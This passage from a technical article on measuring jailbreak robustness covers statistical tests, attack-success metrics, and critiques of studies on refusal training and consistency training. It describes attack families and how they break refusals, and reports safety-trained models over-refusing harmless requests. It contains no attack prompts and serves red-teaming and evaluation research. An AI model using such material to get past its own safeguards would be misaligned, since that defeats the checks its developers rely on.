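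Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because doing so changes the behaviour under test. In the simplest case, with a one-token answer, a model that answers a request 30% of the time at temperature 1 never answers it at temperature 0.

### McNemar's test

The interval shows how large the loss might be. McNemar's test asks whether the wrapper shifts refusal in either direction at all. It ignores the 164 requests that didn't change. If the wrapper had no effect, each of the other 36 would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, like a coin toss. For that many tosses, the standardised imbalance is

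$$z=\frac{34-2}{\sqrt{34+2}}=\frac{32}{6}\approx 5.3$$

An imbalance this large would occur by chance about once in ten million tests.

McNemar's test has several versions, and the choice between them matters when a wrapper changes the outcome of only a few requests. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, discuss a study of 21 children before and after a stem cell transplant, in which seven developed a lung problem and one no longer had it. The standard version gives $p=0.034$ and the exact version $p=0.070$, so only the standard result is significant at the usual 5% level. A wrapper that removed refusal on seven requests and restored it on one would give the same two values, whether the test set had 21 requests or 200.

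The researchers compared the versions in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. At a nominal 5% significance level, the exact version had a false alarm rate of at most 3.7%, so it is needlessly likely to miss real effects. The standard version's rate sometimes exceeded 5%, reaching at most 5.4%. They recommend the *mid-p* version, which gives the observed outcome only half its weight in the exact calculation. Its false alarm rate never exceeded 5% in these scenarios, and it gives $p=0.039$ for the transplant study.

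### What each figure answers

| Figure | Calculation | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapped failure rate | 36/200 = 18% | How often does the model answer a harmful request in this wrapper? |
| Loss of refusal | 32/200 = 16 points | How much less often does it refuse because of the wrapper? |
| Break rate | 34/196 = 17.3% | Of the requests it refused bare, what share did it answer when wrapped? |
| McNemar's test | $z\approx 5.3$ | Could chance alone explain the imbalance in the changes? |

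The break rate is easy to explain, but it would usually be above zero even for a wrapper that had no effect. Responses vary from call to call, so the model would answer some of the prompts it had refused if they were simply sent again without a wrapper. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar null test, which compares two samples from the same model.

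In the example, suppose that in the second round of bare prompts the model answers 2 of the 196 requests it first refused and refuses 2 of the 4 it first answered. The break rate is then 1.0%, but the loss is zero because the changes in the two directions cancel out. This suggests that the wrapper didn't restore refusal on the two requests that changed from answered to refused, and that those changes may be ordinary variation.

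The break rate is more informative than the loss when the model already fails to refuse many bare prompts, because the loss can't be larger than the bare refusal rate. If a model refuses 40% of bare prompts and 5% of wrapped ones, and the wrapper never turns compliance into refusal, the loss is only 35 points even though the wrapper has removed seven eighths of the refusals.

The same result can look much larger or smaller depending on which ratio is reported. The model in the example fails nine times as often with the wrapper (18% against 2%), but its refusals fall by only about a sixth. The factor of nine is also imprecise because it is based on only four failures without the wrapper. It would have been 18 with two such failures and 4.5 with eight. A standard approximation for paired data gives a 95% interval for the factor of about 3.4 to 24.

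The ratio of failure rates doesn't show how common the failures are, since rises from 0.1% to 0.9% and from 10% to 90% are both ninefold. The ratio can't exceed 2 for a model that fails on half of the bare prompts, and it is undefined if the model fails on none of them. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when nobody in a control group falls ill. According to *The Upper Limits of Risk Ratios and Recommendations for Reporting Risk Ratios*, one current recommendation for such studies is to report only the absolute difference. Testers who report a ratio should also report both rates.

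### Eight wrappers on 200 requests

Suppose that the wrapper in the example is one of eight, and that it was the strongest of them on a separate set of requests. With one call per request in each wrapper, the test produces 1,600 wrapped verdicts. These are not 1,600 independent observations, because they come from only 200 requests. A model that stops refusing a request in one wrapper is more likely to stop refusing it in others, so a second verdict on the same request adds less information than a verdict on a new one.

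Suppose the model refuses 142 of the requests in all eight wrappers, answers 24 in exactly one wrapper and answers 34 in two or more, with 144 failures in total. The mean failure rate is $144/1{,}600$, or 9%. Treating the verdicts as independent gives a standard error of 0.72 points. For the correct calculation, let $\bar y_i$ be the share of wrappers in which request $i$ breaks, and $\bar y$ the average of these shares. Then

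$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bar y_i^{\,2}-\bar y^{\,2}\Big)}$$

with $n=200$. If the 34 requests break in between two and eight wrappers each, in numbers that fall off steadily, this comes to about 1.31 points. The 95% interval is then 6.4% to 11.6%, where the naive calculation gives 7.6% to 10.4%.

The naive standard error is 45% too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that Messing (2026) found similar errors, of 40% to 60%, in typical evaluations of language models. In Miller's own data, the correct standard error was 1.9 times the naive one for a set of 250 maths problems in ten languages. That is close to the situation here, where the same question appears in several forms. For two sets of questions about shared reading passages, the factors were 3.05 and 1.10.

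With $m$ wrappers and an average correlation $\rho$ between verdicts on the same request, the effective number of observations is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

In the example $\rho$ is about one third, so the 1,600 verdicts give about as much information as 480 independent ones. If the verdict on each request were the same in all eight wrappers, they would give only as much as 200.

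Resampling gives an interval without a separate formula for each new measure. The tester draws 200 requests at random from the 200 in the test, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each draw includes all of that request's verdicts, bare and wrapped, including those from repeated attempts. The tester calculates the loss, the mean or any other figure from this new set, then repeats the process 10,000 times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results. If some requests are near-duplicates or share a topic, the tester should draw whole groups instead of single requests. *evalci* (2026) is a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons of this kind, with one row of data per test item.

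Resampling requests shows how the result might change with other requests in the same eight wrappers. If only two of those wrappers are role-plays, it doesn't support a claim about role-plays in general, because the two are themselves a very small sample of possible role-plays.

Testing each wrapper separately also increases the chance of a false alarm. Eight independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm up to 34% of the time. The simplest remedy is to require $p$ below $0.05/8$, or about 0.006, for each test.

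### When nothing fails

When the model refuses all 200 wrapped requests, neither of the methods above gives a useful interval. The standard error is zero, and every resampled set also contains 200 refusals, so both methods put the failure rate at exactly 0%.

A better approach is to look for the highest failure rate that could plausibly have produced no failures. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of 200 refusals in a row is $(1-p)^{200}$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the upper limit:

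$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/200}\approx 1.49\%$$

A model that fails on 1.5% of such requests would pass the test about one time in twenty. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* derives the same limit for side effects in small medical trials. For $n$ requests with no failures, the limit is approximately $3/n$. *Missing data as data* attributes this approximation, the rule of three, to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. To lower the limit to 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 requests.

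Extra wrappers are a poor substitute for extra requests. If the model refuses all 200 requests in all eight wrappers, treating the 1,600 verdicts as independent gives an upper limit of $3/1{,}600$, or 0.19%, for the mean failure rate. But if the verdicts on each request always agree across wrappers, the eight wrappers provide no more information than one, and the limit stays at $3/200$, or 1.5%. The tester can't estimate this correlation without any failures, so the cautious choice is to divide 3 by the number of requests.

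The limit also holds only if the judge detects every failure. It rises to about 1.65% if the judge detects 90% of failures, and to about 3% if the judge detects half.

### The mean, the worst wrapper and the union

With eight wrappers, a tester can report the mean failure rate (9% in the example), the failure rate for the strongest wrapper (18%), or the union, which is the share of requests for which refusal fails in at least one wrapper ($58/200$, or 29%). The mean applies to an attacker who picks a wrapper at random. The rate for the strongest wrapper applies to an attacker who knows which one to use and has a single attempt. The union applies to an attacker who tries all eight and can recognise a success.

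The mean is the easiest to distort, since adding eight useless wrappers to the list would halve it. It can also hide severe weaknesses. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 published attacks on ten models with the same requests and judge. GPT-5.1 had a mean ASR of 29.5%, but the rates for individual attacks ranged from 0% to 94%. It is also not always clear what a mean includes. In the comparison of eight attacks by Nguyen and colleagues, the rubric judge's average falls from 26.8% to 24.7% if the bare prompts count as a ninth method.

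In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, published in May 2026, Maple and colleagues propose two measures to go with the best ASR. The *Variant Sensitivity Measure* (VSM) shows how far the best configuration of an attack is from the average one:

$$\mathrm{VSM}=\frac{\text{Best ASR}-\text{Mean ASR}}{\text{Best ASR}}$$

It is 0 when all configurations do equally well and close to 1 when only one of many works. *Union Coverage* (UC) is the share of requests that at least one configuration breaks. If $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of configurations, $\mathcal{S}(v)$ the set of requests that configuration $v$ breaks, and $\mathcal{P}$ the set of all requests, then

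$$\mathrm{UC}=\frac{\big|\bigcup_{v\in\mathcal{V}}\mathcal{S}(v)\big|}{|\mathcal{P}|}$$

For the eight wrappers in the example, VSM is $(18-9)/18=0.5$ and UC is 29%.

Taking VSM into account can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Maple and colleagues imagine one attack with a best ASR of 80% and a VSM of 0.8, and another with a best ASR of 50% and a VSM of 0.2. The mean ASRs are then 16% and 40%, so the attack with the higher best ASR is much weaker on average.

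Their first experiment used an attack in which a helper model revises the request over several rounds. They combined three instruction templates for the helper with one, two or three rounds, and tested the resulting nine configurations on 100 HarmBench requests. On Mistral-7B, the best configuration broke 69% of requests and the mean across configurations was 39.7%, for a VSM of 0.425. Together, the nine configurations broke 88%. They conclude that each template breaks requests that the others miss, and that looking only at the best configuration underestimates how many requests are vulnerable.

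But trying every template takes more attempts. With three rounds each, the three templates can use nine target calls per request, while the best one alone uses at most three. When both are limited to three calls, the order reverses, with the best template breaking 69% of requests in three rounds and the three templates together breaking 48% with one round each.

A union can exceed the best single rate even if the templates don't break different kinds of request. With one round, the templates broke 24%, 19% and 17% of requests. If the results had been independent and every request equally hard, the expected union would have been 49%, almost exactly what the researchers measured. A single template with a 20% chance of breaking each request would also be expected to reach 49% over three runs. The gap between the best template and the union therefore isn't evidence that the templates complement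 each other. Showing that would have required comparing the union with three separate runs of the best template, but the researchers ran each configuration only once per request.

VSM has a different weakness, because it depends on which configurations the tester includes. In a second experiment, Maple and colleagues tested an encoding attack with 36 combinations of two settings. On Mistral-7B, the best combination succeeded on 81% of requests, the mean success rate was 15.9%, and VSM was 0.80. Many combinations never succeeded. Keeping only the six combinations that use the best value of one setting lowers VSM to 0.19.

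That value is the strongest "encoding", but by the paper's definition it leaves every letter unchanged. The paper gives no failure rate for bare prompts, so we can't tell how much of the 81% is due to the wrapper.

In the invented test, the union is compared with eight calls using the bare prompt. Suppose 12 requests (6%) get an answer at least once in those eight calls. With equal numbers of attempts, the difference is 23 points, whereas comparing the union with a single bare call would give 27.

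### The case for measures beyond ASR

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a systematisation of research on jailbreaks, argues that the field relies too heavily on ASR. Of the 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys it reviewed, 20 measured attacks by ASR alone. An attack with a high ASR may not work reliably when repeated, and two attacks with similar rates may exploit different weaknesses that call for different defences. A defence can also do well on ASR by making the model give safe but uninformative responses to everything.

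An alternative, the Security Cube, adds measures for attacks, defences and judges. The attack measures cover stability between runs, transfer to other models, the tokens and time used, and how far successful prompts differ from failed ones in the model's activations. The defence measures add the effect on ordinary tasks and the extra computation. The judge measures include agreement with people and cost.

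The ranking of 13 attacks, tested on ten models, depended on the measure used. The attack with the highest average ASR, 66.6%, had the worst stability score. On Llama-3-8B, the most stable attack used about 444,000 tokens per goal, while the attack that used the fewest tokens needed about 900. These results support the paper's main point, because a table of ASRs alone would not have shown the differences in stability and token use.

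Xu and colleagues define an attack's stability score as the standard deviation of its success rates across requests, with lower meaning more stable. But most of the scores they publish for individual questions match $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the standard deviation of ten yes-or-no outcomes when a share $p$ of them succeeds. By that formula, an attack that always fails gets the same perfect score of 0 as one that always succeeds, and an attack that works half the time gets the worst possible score, 0.5. A report that gives the stability score should therefore also give the success rate.

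Their *concentration index* (CIPA) measures whether an attack works on many models or only a few. If $\alpha_i$ is its ASR on model $i$, then

$$\mathrm{CIPA}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\frac{\alpha_i}{\sum_{j}\alpha_j}\Big)^2$$

With ten models, the index is 0.1 if the attack is equally effective on all of them and 1 if it works on only one. The index is therefore 0.1 whether an attack succeeds 1% or 90% of the time on every model.

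Measures that divide one rate by another can mislead in the same way as the ninefold increase in the example. The transfer ratio is an attack's success rate on a new model divided by its rate on the model it was developed on. The attack with the highest average ratio, 2.62, worked on only 11.4% of requests after transfer. The prompts that worked best after transfer succeeded on 43.4% of requests but had a ratio of 0.46.

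The defence success rate is the share of an attack's successes that the defence prevents. On Llama-3-8B, adding a safety reminder to the system prompt scored 100% against one attack and 78.8% against another. But the reminder lowered the first attack's ASR by only 11 percentage points, from 11% to 0%, and the second's by 52 points, from 66% to about 14%.

Xu and colleagues measure a judge's disagreement with people as the difference between the overall attack success rates that their verdicts give. A judge that misses ten real failures to refuse and wrongly flags ten refusals as failures would therefore have a disagreement of zero. For this reason, Nguyen and colleagues want testers to check individual verdicts as well as the totals.

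The most useful of these additions for testing learned refusal are cost, the effect on harmless use and the accuracy of the judge. The curve of ASR against $B$ shows much of what a stability score is meant to capture, and shows it more clearly. Transfer helps show whether an attack threatens other models, and the activations may help explain why a wrapper works. But none of the Security Cube's measures for attacks subtracts the failure rate on bare prompts, so a tester who used all of them would still need a bare condition to estimate the loss of refusal.

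### A filled-in report

Nguyen and colleagues list the records another team would need to check or repeat a jailbreak evaluation, including the definition of success, the origin of the requests, failed calls and retries, and the outcome for every request in every condition. Maple and colleagues add the attack success rate (ASR) of each configuration to this list. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend repeating the complete experiment, because several responses within one run don't show how much results vary between runs.

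The table below combines these records for the invented test. Its curve for wrapped prompts averages over every choice of $B$ wrappers from the eight. The interval for the judge-corrected loss would be wider if it included the uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Named checkpoint, 16-bit weights, developer's chat template, no system prompt; temperature 1.0, at most 1,024 tokens per response |
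| Requests | 200 harmful and 200 harmless, all unpublished, with near-duplicates removed; harmful requests chosen by a written policy |
| Wrappers | Eight fixed English texts, two each for role-play, claimed authority, output format and added context; strongest wrapper chosen on 100 other harmful requests |
| Budget | One user message per call. Each request gets one call in each wrapper and eight bare calls, 6,400 in total. No early stopping and no helper model. |
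| Failure of refusal | Any attempt to do what the base request asks, however poor; no responses labelled "neither" |
| Judge accuracy | True positive rate 90% in both conditions; false positive rate 1% on bare prompts and 5% on wrapped ones, from human labels |
| Refusal of bare prompts | 196/200 = 98% on the first call (95% interval 95.0% to 99.2%) |
| Refusal in the strongest wrapper | 164/200 = 82% (76.1% to 86.7%) |
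| Loss of refusal | 16 points (10.6 to 21.4); 34 requests changed from refused to answered and 2 the other way; McNemar mid-p below 0.001 |
| Loss after judge correction | 14.2 points (7.8 to 20.6, treating the judge's error rates as exact) |
| Break rate | 34/196 = 17.3%; 2/196 = 1.0% when the bare prompt is sent again |
| Failures across wrappers | Mean 9% (6.4% to 11.6%), strongest 18%, union 29% (22.7% to 35.3%), VSM 0.5; rate for each wrapper in the released data |
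| ASR at $B$ = 1, 2, 4, 8 | Bare: 2.0%, 3.2%, 4.5%, 6.0%. Wrapped: 9.0%, 14.5%, 21.3%, 29.0%. |
| Refusal of harmless requests | 3% bare (1.4% to 6.4%); 7% in the strongest wrapper (4.2% to 11.4%) |
| Repeat runs | One complete run, so variation between runs is unknown |
| Released data | Every verdict by request, condition and call; log of failed calls, retries and tokens |

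## What matched tests show about refusal training

A tester can isolate the effect of training on refusal by changing only the model's training and keeping the requests, wrappers, attack budget and judge the same. Open model families make this possible because their developers release checkpoints from successive training stages.

### Four checkpoints of one model

Ehghaghi and colleagues compared four checkpoints of Tulu 3, an open family built on Llama-3.1, all with 8 billion parameters. The base model has had no chat training. The other three come after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training, and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check, such as the result of a calculation. Every checkpoint faced the same 200 HarmBench requests, with up to ten steps per request and ten random seeds. A compressed copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct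 served as the judge. These are the percentages of requests broken within ten steps:

| Attack | Base | Fine-tuning | Preference training | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 100 | 50 | 67 | 90 |
| Iterative rewriting | 100 | 42 | 75 | 79 |
| Gradient search | 100 | 31 | 52 | 54 |

The checkpoint after fine-tuning was the most robust against all three attacks, and later training undid part of the gain. On JailbreakBench the template rates were almost the same (100, 51, 73 and 88), though the two sets share some requests. OLMo 3 was also safest after fine-tuning. Preference training then raised its rate of unsafe answers, but reinforcement learning lowered it, so the last stage doesn't always make a model less safe.

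The rise after fine-tuning has at least three possible causes. A later checkpoint may refuse less, follow all instructions more faithfully, or write answers detailed enough for the judge to flag. Preference training raised the rates for all three attacks by 17 to 33 points, which suggests a general loss of refusal or gain in willingness to answer. RLVR raised the template rate by another 23 points but the other two by only 4 and 2, whereas a general loss of refusal should have helped all three attacks. The templates mostly consist of instructions about role, format or opening words, and some require the model to decode the request, so better instruction-following may explain much of the rise after RLVR.

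Ehghaghi and colleagues blame the training methods instead. They suggest that the preference data contained too few adversarial examples, and that RLVR's pass-or-fail rewards gave too little weight to well-judged refusals. They cite earlier work for both explanations but test neither.

To decide between these explanations, we would need results at every checkpoint for bare prompts and for harmless requests in the same templates. The study reports neither, and its attacks mix bare and wrapped prompts. The first and ninth calls in the paper's printed template sequence send the request unchanged, and the rewriting attack also starts with the bare request. Some attacks may have succeeded with the bare request alone, so we can't calculate from these figures how much the wrappers reduce refusal.

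Judge errors could also raise the ASR of a more helpful checkpoint. The judge reads the attack's latest prompt and the response, but not the base request. In one published example of a "successful" attack, ten rounds of rewriting turned a request for help with illegal downloads into a question about sharing open-source software, and the judge marked the harmless answer as unsafe. A checkpoint that answers more harmless questions gives the judge more chances to make this mistake, even if it refuses as many harmful requests as before.

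### One safety-trained model under three attacks

Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with additional reinforcement learning for safety. Ehghaghi and colleagues put both versions through the same test. The last two rows of the table are calculated from their results.

| Attack | Qwen3-4B | SafeRL version | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative rewriting | 98 | 75 | −23 |
| Templates | 86 | 83 | −3 |
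| Gradient search | 36 | 67 | +31 |
| Mean of the three | 73 | 75 | +2 |
| Strongest of the three | 98 | 83 | −15 |

Testing with only rewriting would show a large improvement, while testing with only gradient search would show serious damage. Results on JailbreakBench were similar, with changes of −22, +1 and +35 points.

A single robustness score has to weight the attacks somehow. If the weights are $w_R$ for rewriting, $w_T$ for templates and $w_G$ for gradient search, and they add up to 1, the change in the score is

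$$\Delta = -23\,w_R - 3\,w_T + 31\,w_G$$

With equal weights, the average ASR rises by about 2 points. With 20% on gradient search and 40% on each of the other two attacks, it falls by about 4 points. The choice of weights depends on the threat model. Gradient search deserves little weight if attackers can neither get the model's parameters nor find suffixes on a similar model, but Qwen3-4B's parameters are public, so a developer who deploys it can't ignore that attack. Whatever the weights, the three separate figures are more useful than an average.

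To explain why safety training made the model easier to break, Ehghaghi and colleagues point to a mismatch between training and test. The safety training used adversarial prompts in natural language, and gradient search produces strings that don't resemble them. This mismatch would explain a lack of improvement, but not why the attack success rate nearly doubled.

Another possibility is that the SafeRL version fails more often on bare prompts, as scored by this judge. Gradient search starts with the plain request followed by 20 exclamation marks and gradually replaces them, so its first few prompts are nearly bare. The rewriting attack starts with the bare request itself, and at small budgets the original Qwen3-4B was more robust under that attack too. The SafeRL version became more robust than the original only after more rewriting. Under the judge's instructions, a response is safe only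 if it refuses without giving any harmful detail or answers a clearly harmless reading of the request. If the safety training taught the model to give cautious partial answers, the judge may have counted many of them as failures. Publishing both versions' failure rates on bare prompts would largely settle this.

The change under templates was small overall, but it varied by topic. The risk that template attacks produced per unit of computation fell for harassment and general harm and rose for cybercrime and illegal activities. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that safety training data covers some topics much better than others.

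### Consistency training

Most safety training needs someone to supply good refusals. Consistency training, which Irpan and colleagues used, takes them from the model itself, assuming that it already refuses the request without an adversarial wrapper.

1. Take harmful requests from HarmBench and put each one in several wrappers, such as role-plays, added prefixes or suffixes, and long lists of harmless requests.
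2. Have the current model respond to the bare prompt and to each wrapped version.
3. Keep the pairs where the model refuses the bare prompt and answers the wrapped one. This left between 830 and 1,330 examples, depending on the model.
4. Train the model to give its own bare response when it receives the wrapped prompt.

Write $p$ for the bare prompt, $p'$ for the wrapped one and $\pi_0$ for the model before this training. The output version of the method minimises

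$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}(\theta)=-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid p',y_{<t}),\qquad y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid p)$$

This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that the target $y$ is the model's response to a different prompt.

The activation version leaves the response out and tries to make the model process the two prompts alike. If $h_{t,\ell}$ is the activation vector at token $t$ and layer $\ell$, the loss is

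$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\ell}\Big[\big\lVert h^{\theta}_{t,\ell}(p')-h^{0}_{t,\ell}(p)\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

where the superscript 0 marks the model before training. Wrapped and bare prompts have different lengths, so the average covers only the run of tokens that both prompts share at the end. When Irpan and colleagues tried to match activations at every token position, training became unstable.

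They tested the resulting models on 1,068 wrapped prompts built from ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests, and on 2,040 adversarial prompts from WildguardTest. The table also includes preference training on the same pairs, which rewards the response to the bare prompt and penalises the response to the wrapped one. All figures are percentages. "Answered" is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts that the model didn't refuse.

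| Model | Training | ClearHarm ASR | WildguardTest ASR | XSTest answered | WildJailbreak answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Activations | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Outputs | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Preference pairs | 3.5 | 8.1 | 83.7 | 63.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | None | 76.4 | 55.5 | 93.0 | 97.1 |
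| Gemma 3 27B | Activations | 56.3 | 38.7 | 94.2 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Outputs | 11.0 | 18.4 | 93.0 | 89.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Preference pairs | 5.6 | 14.1 | 86.0 | 76.2 |

Training on outputs cut attack success rate (ASR) far more than training on activations did, but it also made the models answer fewer harmless prompts. Averaged over the two harmless sets, the share answered fell by about 18 percentage points on Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 4 on Gemma 3 27B. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, training on preference pairs resulted in nearly the same ASR as training on outputs, but it made the model refuse over a third of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts.

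These losses in helpfulness depend on the training setup as well as the method. Irpan and colleagues ran each method at several learning rates and chose the run with the best balance of safety and helpfulness on separate validation sets, but some milder runs lost less helpfulness. To compare the methods alone, they also left out the harmless training examples that developers normally add to limit over-refusal.

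The over-refusal figures are also less certain than the ASR figures. When the researchers checked the judge's verdicts by hand, they agreed with 91% of 80 verdicts about harmful answers, but with only 79% of 104 verdicts about refusals of harmless prompts. They had picked difficult cases, so agreement over the whole test was probably higher.

To test whether it matters that the refusals come from the model itself, Irpan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on responses from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash. Compared with training on the model's own outputs, ASR fell a little less, to 11.2% and 13.9%, but the model answered clearly more of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts (87.5%). However, training on another model's responses lowered scores on a general knowledge test, by half a point on this model and by 1.6 points on the two Gemma 3 models.

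### A second attempt with different data

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, found far less benefit from training on outputs. They trained five open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, using requests from WildJailbreak. A similar filter kept 65 to 175 of 400 requests per model. They then tested every model on 100 prompts each from ClearHarm, JailbreakBench and a held-out part of WildJailbreak.

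ASR fell in only five of the 15 combinations of model and source, and the average over all 15 rose from 27.2% to 27.9%. On Gemma 3 27B, the ClearHarm rate rose from 49% to 51%, whereas Irpan and colleagues had reduced it from 76.4% to 11.0% on the same model. A change of a few points means little with 100 prompts, but chance can't explain such a large difference between the studies. The training requests, the wrappers and the amount of training data all differed, so we don't know which of these mattered. A developer can't assume that the method works without testing it on their own model.

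Gautam and colleagues also tried a version that matches attention, meaning how much each token draws on every other token, between the bare and wrapped prompts. It lowered ASR in 11 of the 15 combinations, with larger drops on ClearHarm and JailbreakBench than on the held-out part of its training source. But on Qwen3-4B, which had refused nearly everything, it raised ASR from 2–6% to 22–27%. Averaging over models would hide this failure, just as averaging over attacks hides the change in SafeRL.

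Their experiments with other goals show that training can change refusal without ever mentioning it. They trained Gemma 3 27B to stay calm when a user repeatedly rejects its answers, and its ASR on ClearHarm rose from 49% to 87%. They suggest that the model learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a harmful request. This supports the suspicion, raised about Tulu 3, that a rise in ASR can come from a broader habit of complying.

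### Wrappers absent from training

A fixed refusal text may teach a model to recognise particular prompts instead of ignoring wrappers in general. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, tried to avoid this by training on responses that the model writes during training. The model answers the wrapped prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model, which receives only the bare prompt, scores every token of that answer. The score for token $t$ is

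$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid p',y_{<t})-\log\pi_0(y_t\mid p,y_{<t})$$

If $\delta_t$ is large, the wrapper has made the token much more likely than it would be after the bare prompt, and training lowers that token's probability. Because the model keeps producing new answers, training corrects the mistakes it currently makes.

The training set paired 100 HarmBench requests with versions from an automated rewriting attack. The test set contained 100 other HarmBench requests rewritten in the same way, so the requests were new but the wrapper family was not. A harder test used an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning against each target separately. These are the success rates for the two Qwen3 models, in per cent:

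| Model | Training | New requests, same family | Attacker trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Fixed outputs | 0 | about 12 |
| Qwen3-4B | Own responses | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Fixed outputs | 4 | about 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Own responses | 0 | 1 |

Without consistency training, the rates on the fixed prompts were 32% for Qwen3-4B and 38% for Qwen3-8B. The trained attacker broke an average of 97% of requests on the models without this training, which also included gpt-oss-20b.

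The fixed prompts hardly distinguish the two methods. With no failures in 100 requests, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. The trained attacker does reveal a difference on Qwen3-4B, where the gap between the two tests is 12 points for fixed outputs and zero for the model's own responses. That gap isn't a pure measure of how badly the training transfers to new wrappers, because the trained attacker is also much stronger. (The abstract says that the fixed-output models withstood 87% of attacks on average, but the separate results imply about 95%.)

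*AttentionSwitch* (2026) comes closer to comparing seen and unseen families. Its defence learns which attention heads to strengthen or weaken so that the model rejects attacks. A version trained on plain harmful requests, handwritten templates and optimised suffixes rejected 96.58% of attacks on average, while a version trained on the plain requests alone rejected 96.44%. Over-refusal was about 10% for both.

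This is good evidence that the defence doesn't need to be trained on wrapped examples to work well overall. But both rates are averages over all the attacks in the test, so small gains on other families could hide a large loss on one unseen family. The method also differs from ordinary refusal training, which may depend much more on its training examples.

A cleaner experiment would leave out one family at a time. For a wrapper family $f$, let $M_{+f}$ be a model trained on every family, and $M_{-f}$ a model with the same amount of training but no examples from $f$. The gap for that family is

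$$G_f=\mathrm{ASR}_f(M_{-f})-\mathrm{ASR}_f(M_{+f})$$

Both terms use the same requests, wrappers and judge, so a stronger attack can't be mistaken for an unfamiliar one. Each model also needs to be tested on the requests without wrappers and on harmless requests in the same wrappers. With three families, the experiment takes four training runs, which is feasible for small open models. The size of the gap could be quite different for a frontier model, since a larger model may understand wrappers that a small one can't and may generalise better from its training examples.

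Even with this design, a loss of ability could look like better refusal. After consistency training on fixed outputs against jailbreaks, none of the 100 fixed prompts jailbroke gpt-oss-20b. But its accuracy fell below 10% on three general tests covering science questions, instruction-following and mathematics, and Han and colleagues report that it refused many more harmless requests. A model that can barely follow instructions is unlikely to help with any request, harmful or harmless, so its perfect score is weak evidence that its refusal improved.

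## What fixed wrappers miss, and how deployed models are tested

A wrapper that gets a model to answer a harmful request proves a weakness, but a failure shows only that this attack didn't work within this budget. The model may be robust, or the wrapper may have been a poor fit for it, or another hundred attempts might have worked. This ambiguity matters most for deployed models, because developers mainly publish the share of attacks that failed.

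### What a failed attack leaves open

Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the set of all wrappers that the budget allows and $T$ the few that a tester has tried. Write $p_\tau(P)$ for the chance that the model fails to refuse request $P$ inside wrapper $\tau$. An attacker who always picked the best permitted wrapper for each request would succeed at the rate on the left:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\max_{\tau\in\mathcal{T}}p_\tau(P)\Big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\max_{\tau\in T}p_\tau(P)\Big]$$

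A test can estimate only the right side. Trying more wrappers can raise that estimate but never lower it, so the test gives a lower bound on the worst-case failure rate but no upper bound. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defines worst-case robustness for image classifiers with the same kind of maximum and notes that it is usually intractable to compute.

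Carlini and colleagues also explain why a large number of random tests can't show that a system is robust. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker doesn't choose inputs at random and may find that failure quickly. They call robustness a negative goal, because a defence is effective only if no attack can get past it.

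A failed attack is more informative if the tester can show that the attack works where it should. Several of the checks that Carlini and colleagues recommend for image classifiers also suit wrappers. One is to attack a similar model that lacks the defence. If a wrapper gets no useful answers even from a model with little refusal training, it probably garbles the request, and its failure on the target is weak evidence about refusal. Another is to double the length of the search. If the success rate rises, the original search was too short. Attacks on chat models often fail this check because ASR@B can keep rising over hundreds of attempts, so a reported failure is hard to interpret unless the budget is also reported.

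### What a fixed set is good for

If a tester sends the same wrapped prompts to two versions of a model, with the same settings and judge, neither version can benefit from a weaker attacker. A fixed set is also easy to rerun after every change to the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post on the safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model, describes regression tests like this, which check that jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing no longer work.

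The comparison becomes unreliable once developers train against the set, because a fall in ASR may then show only that the model recognises these wrappers. Carlini and colleagues warn that training and testing with the same attack probably overestimates robustness, even if that attack was the strongest known. It may no longer be the strongest against a model trained on it.

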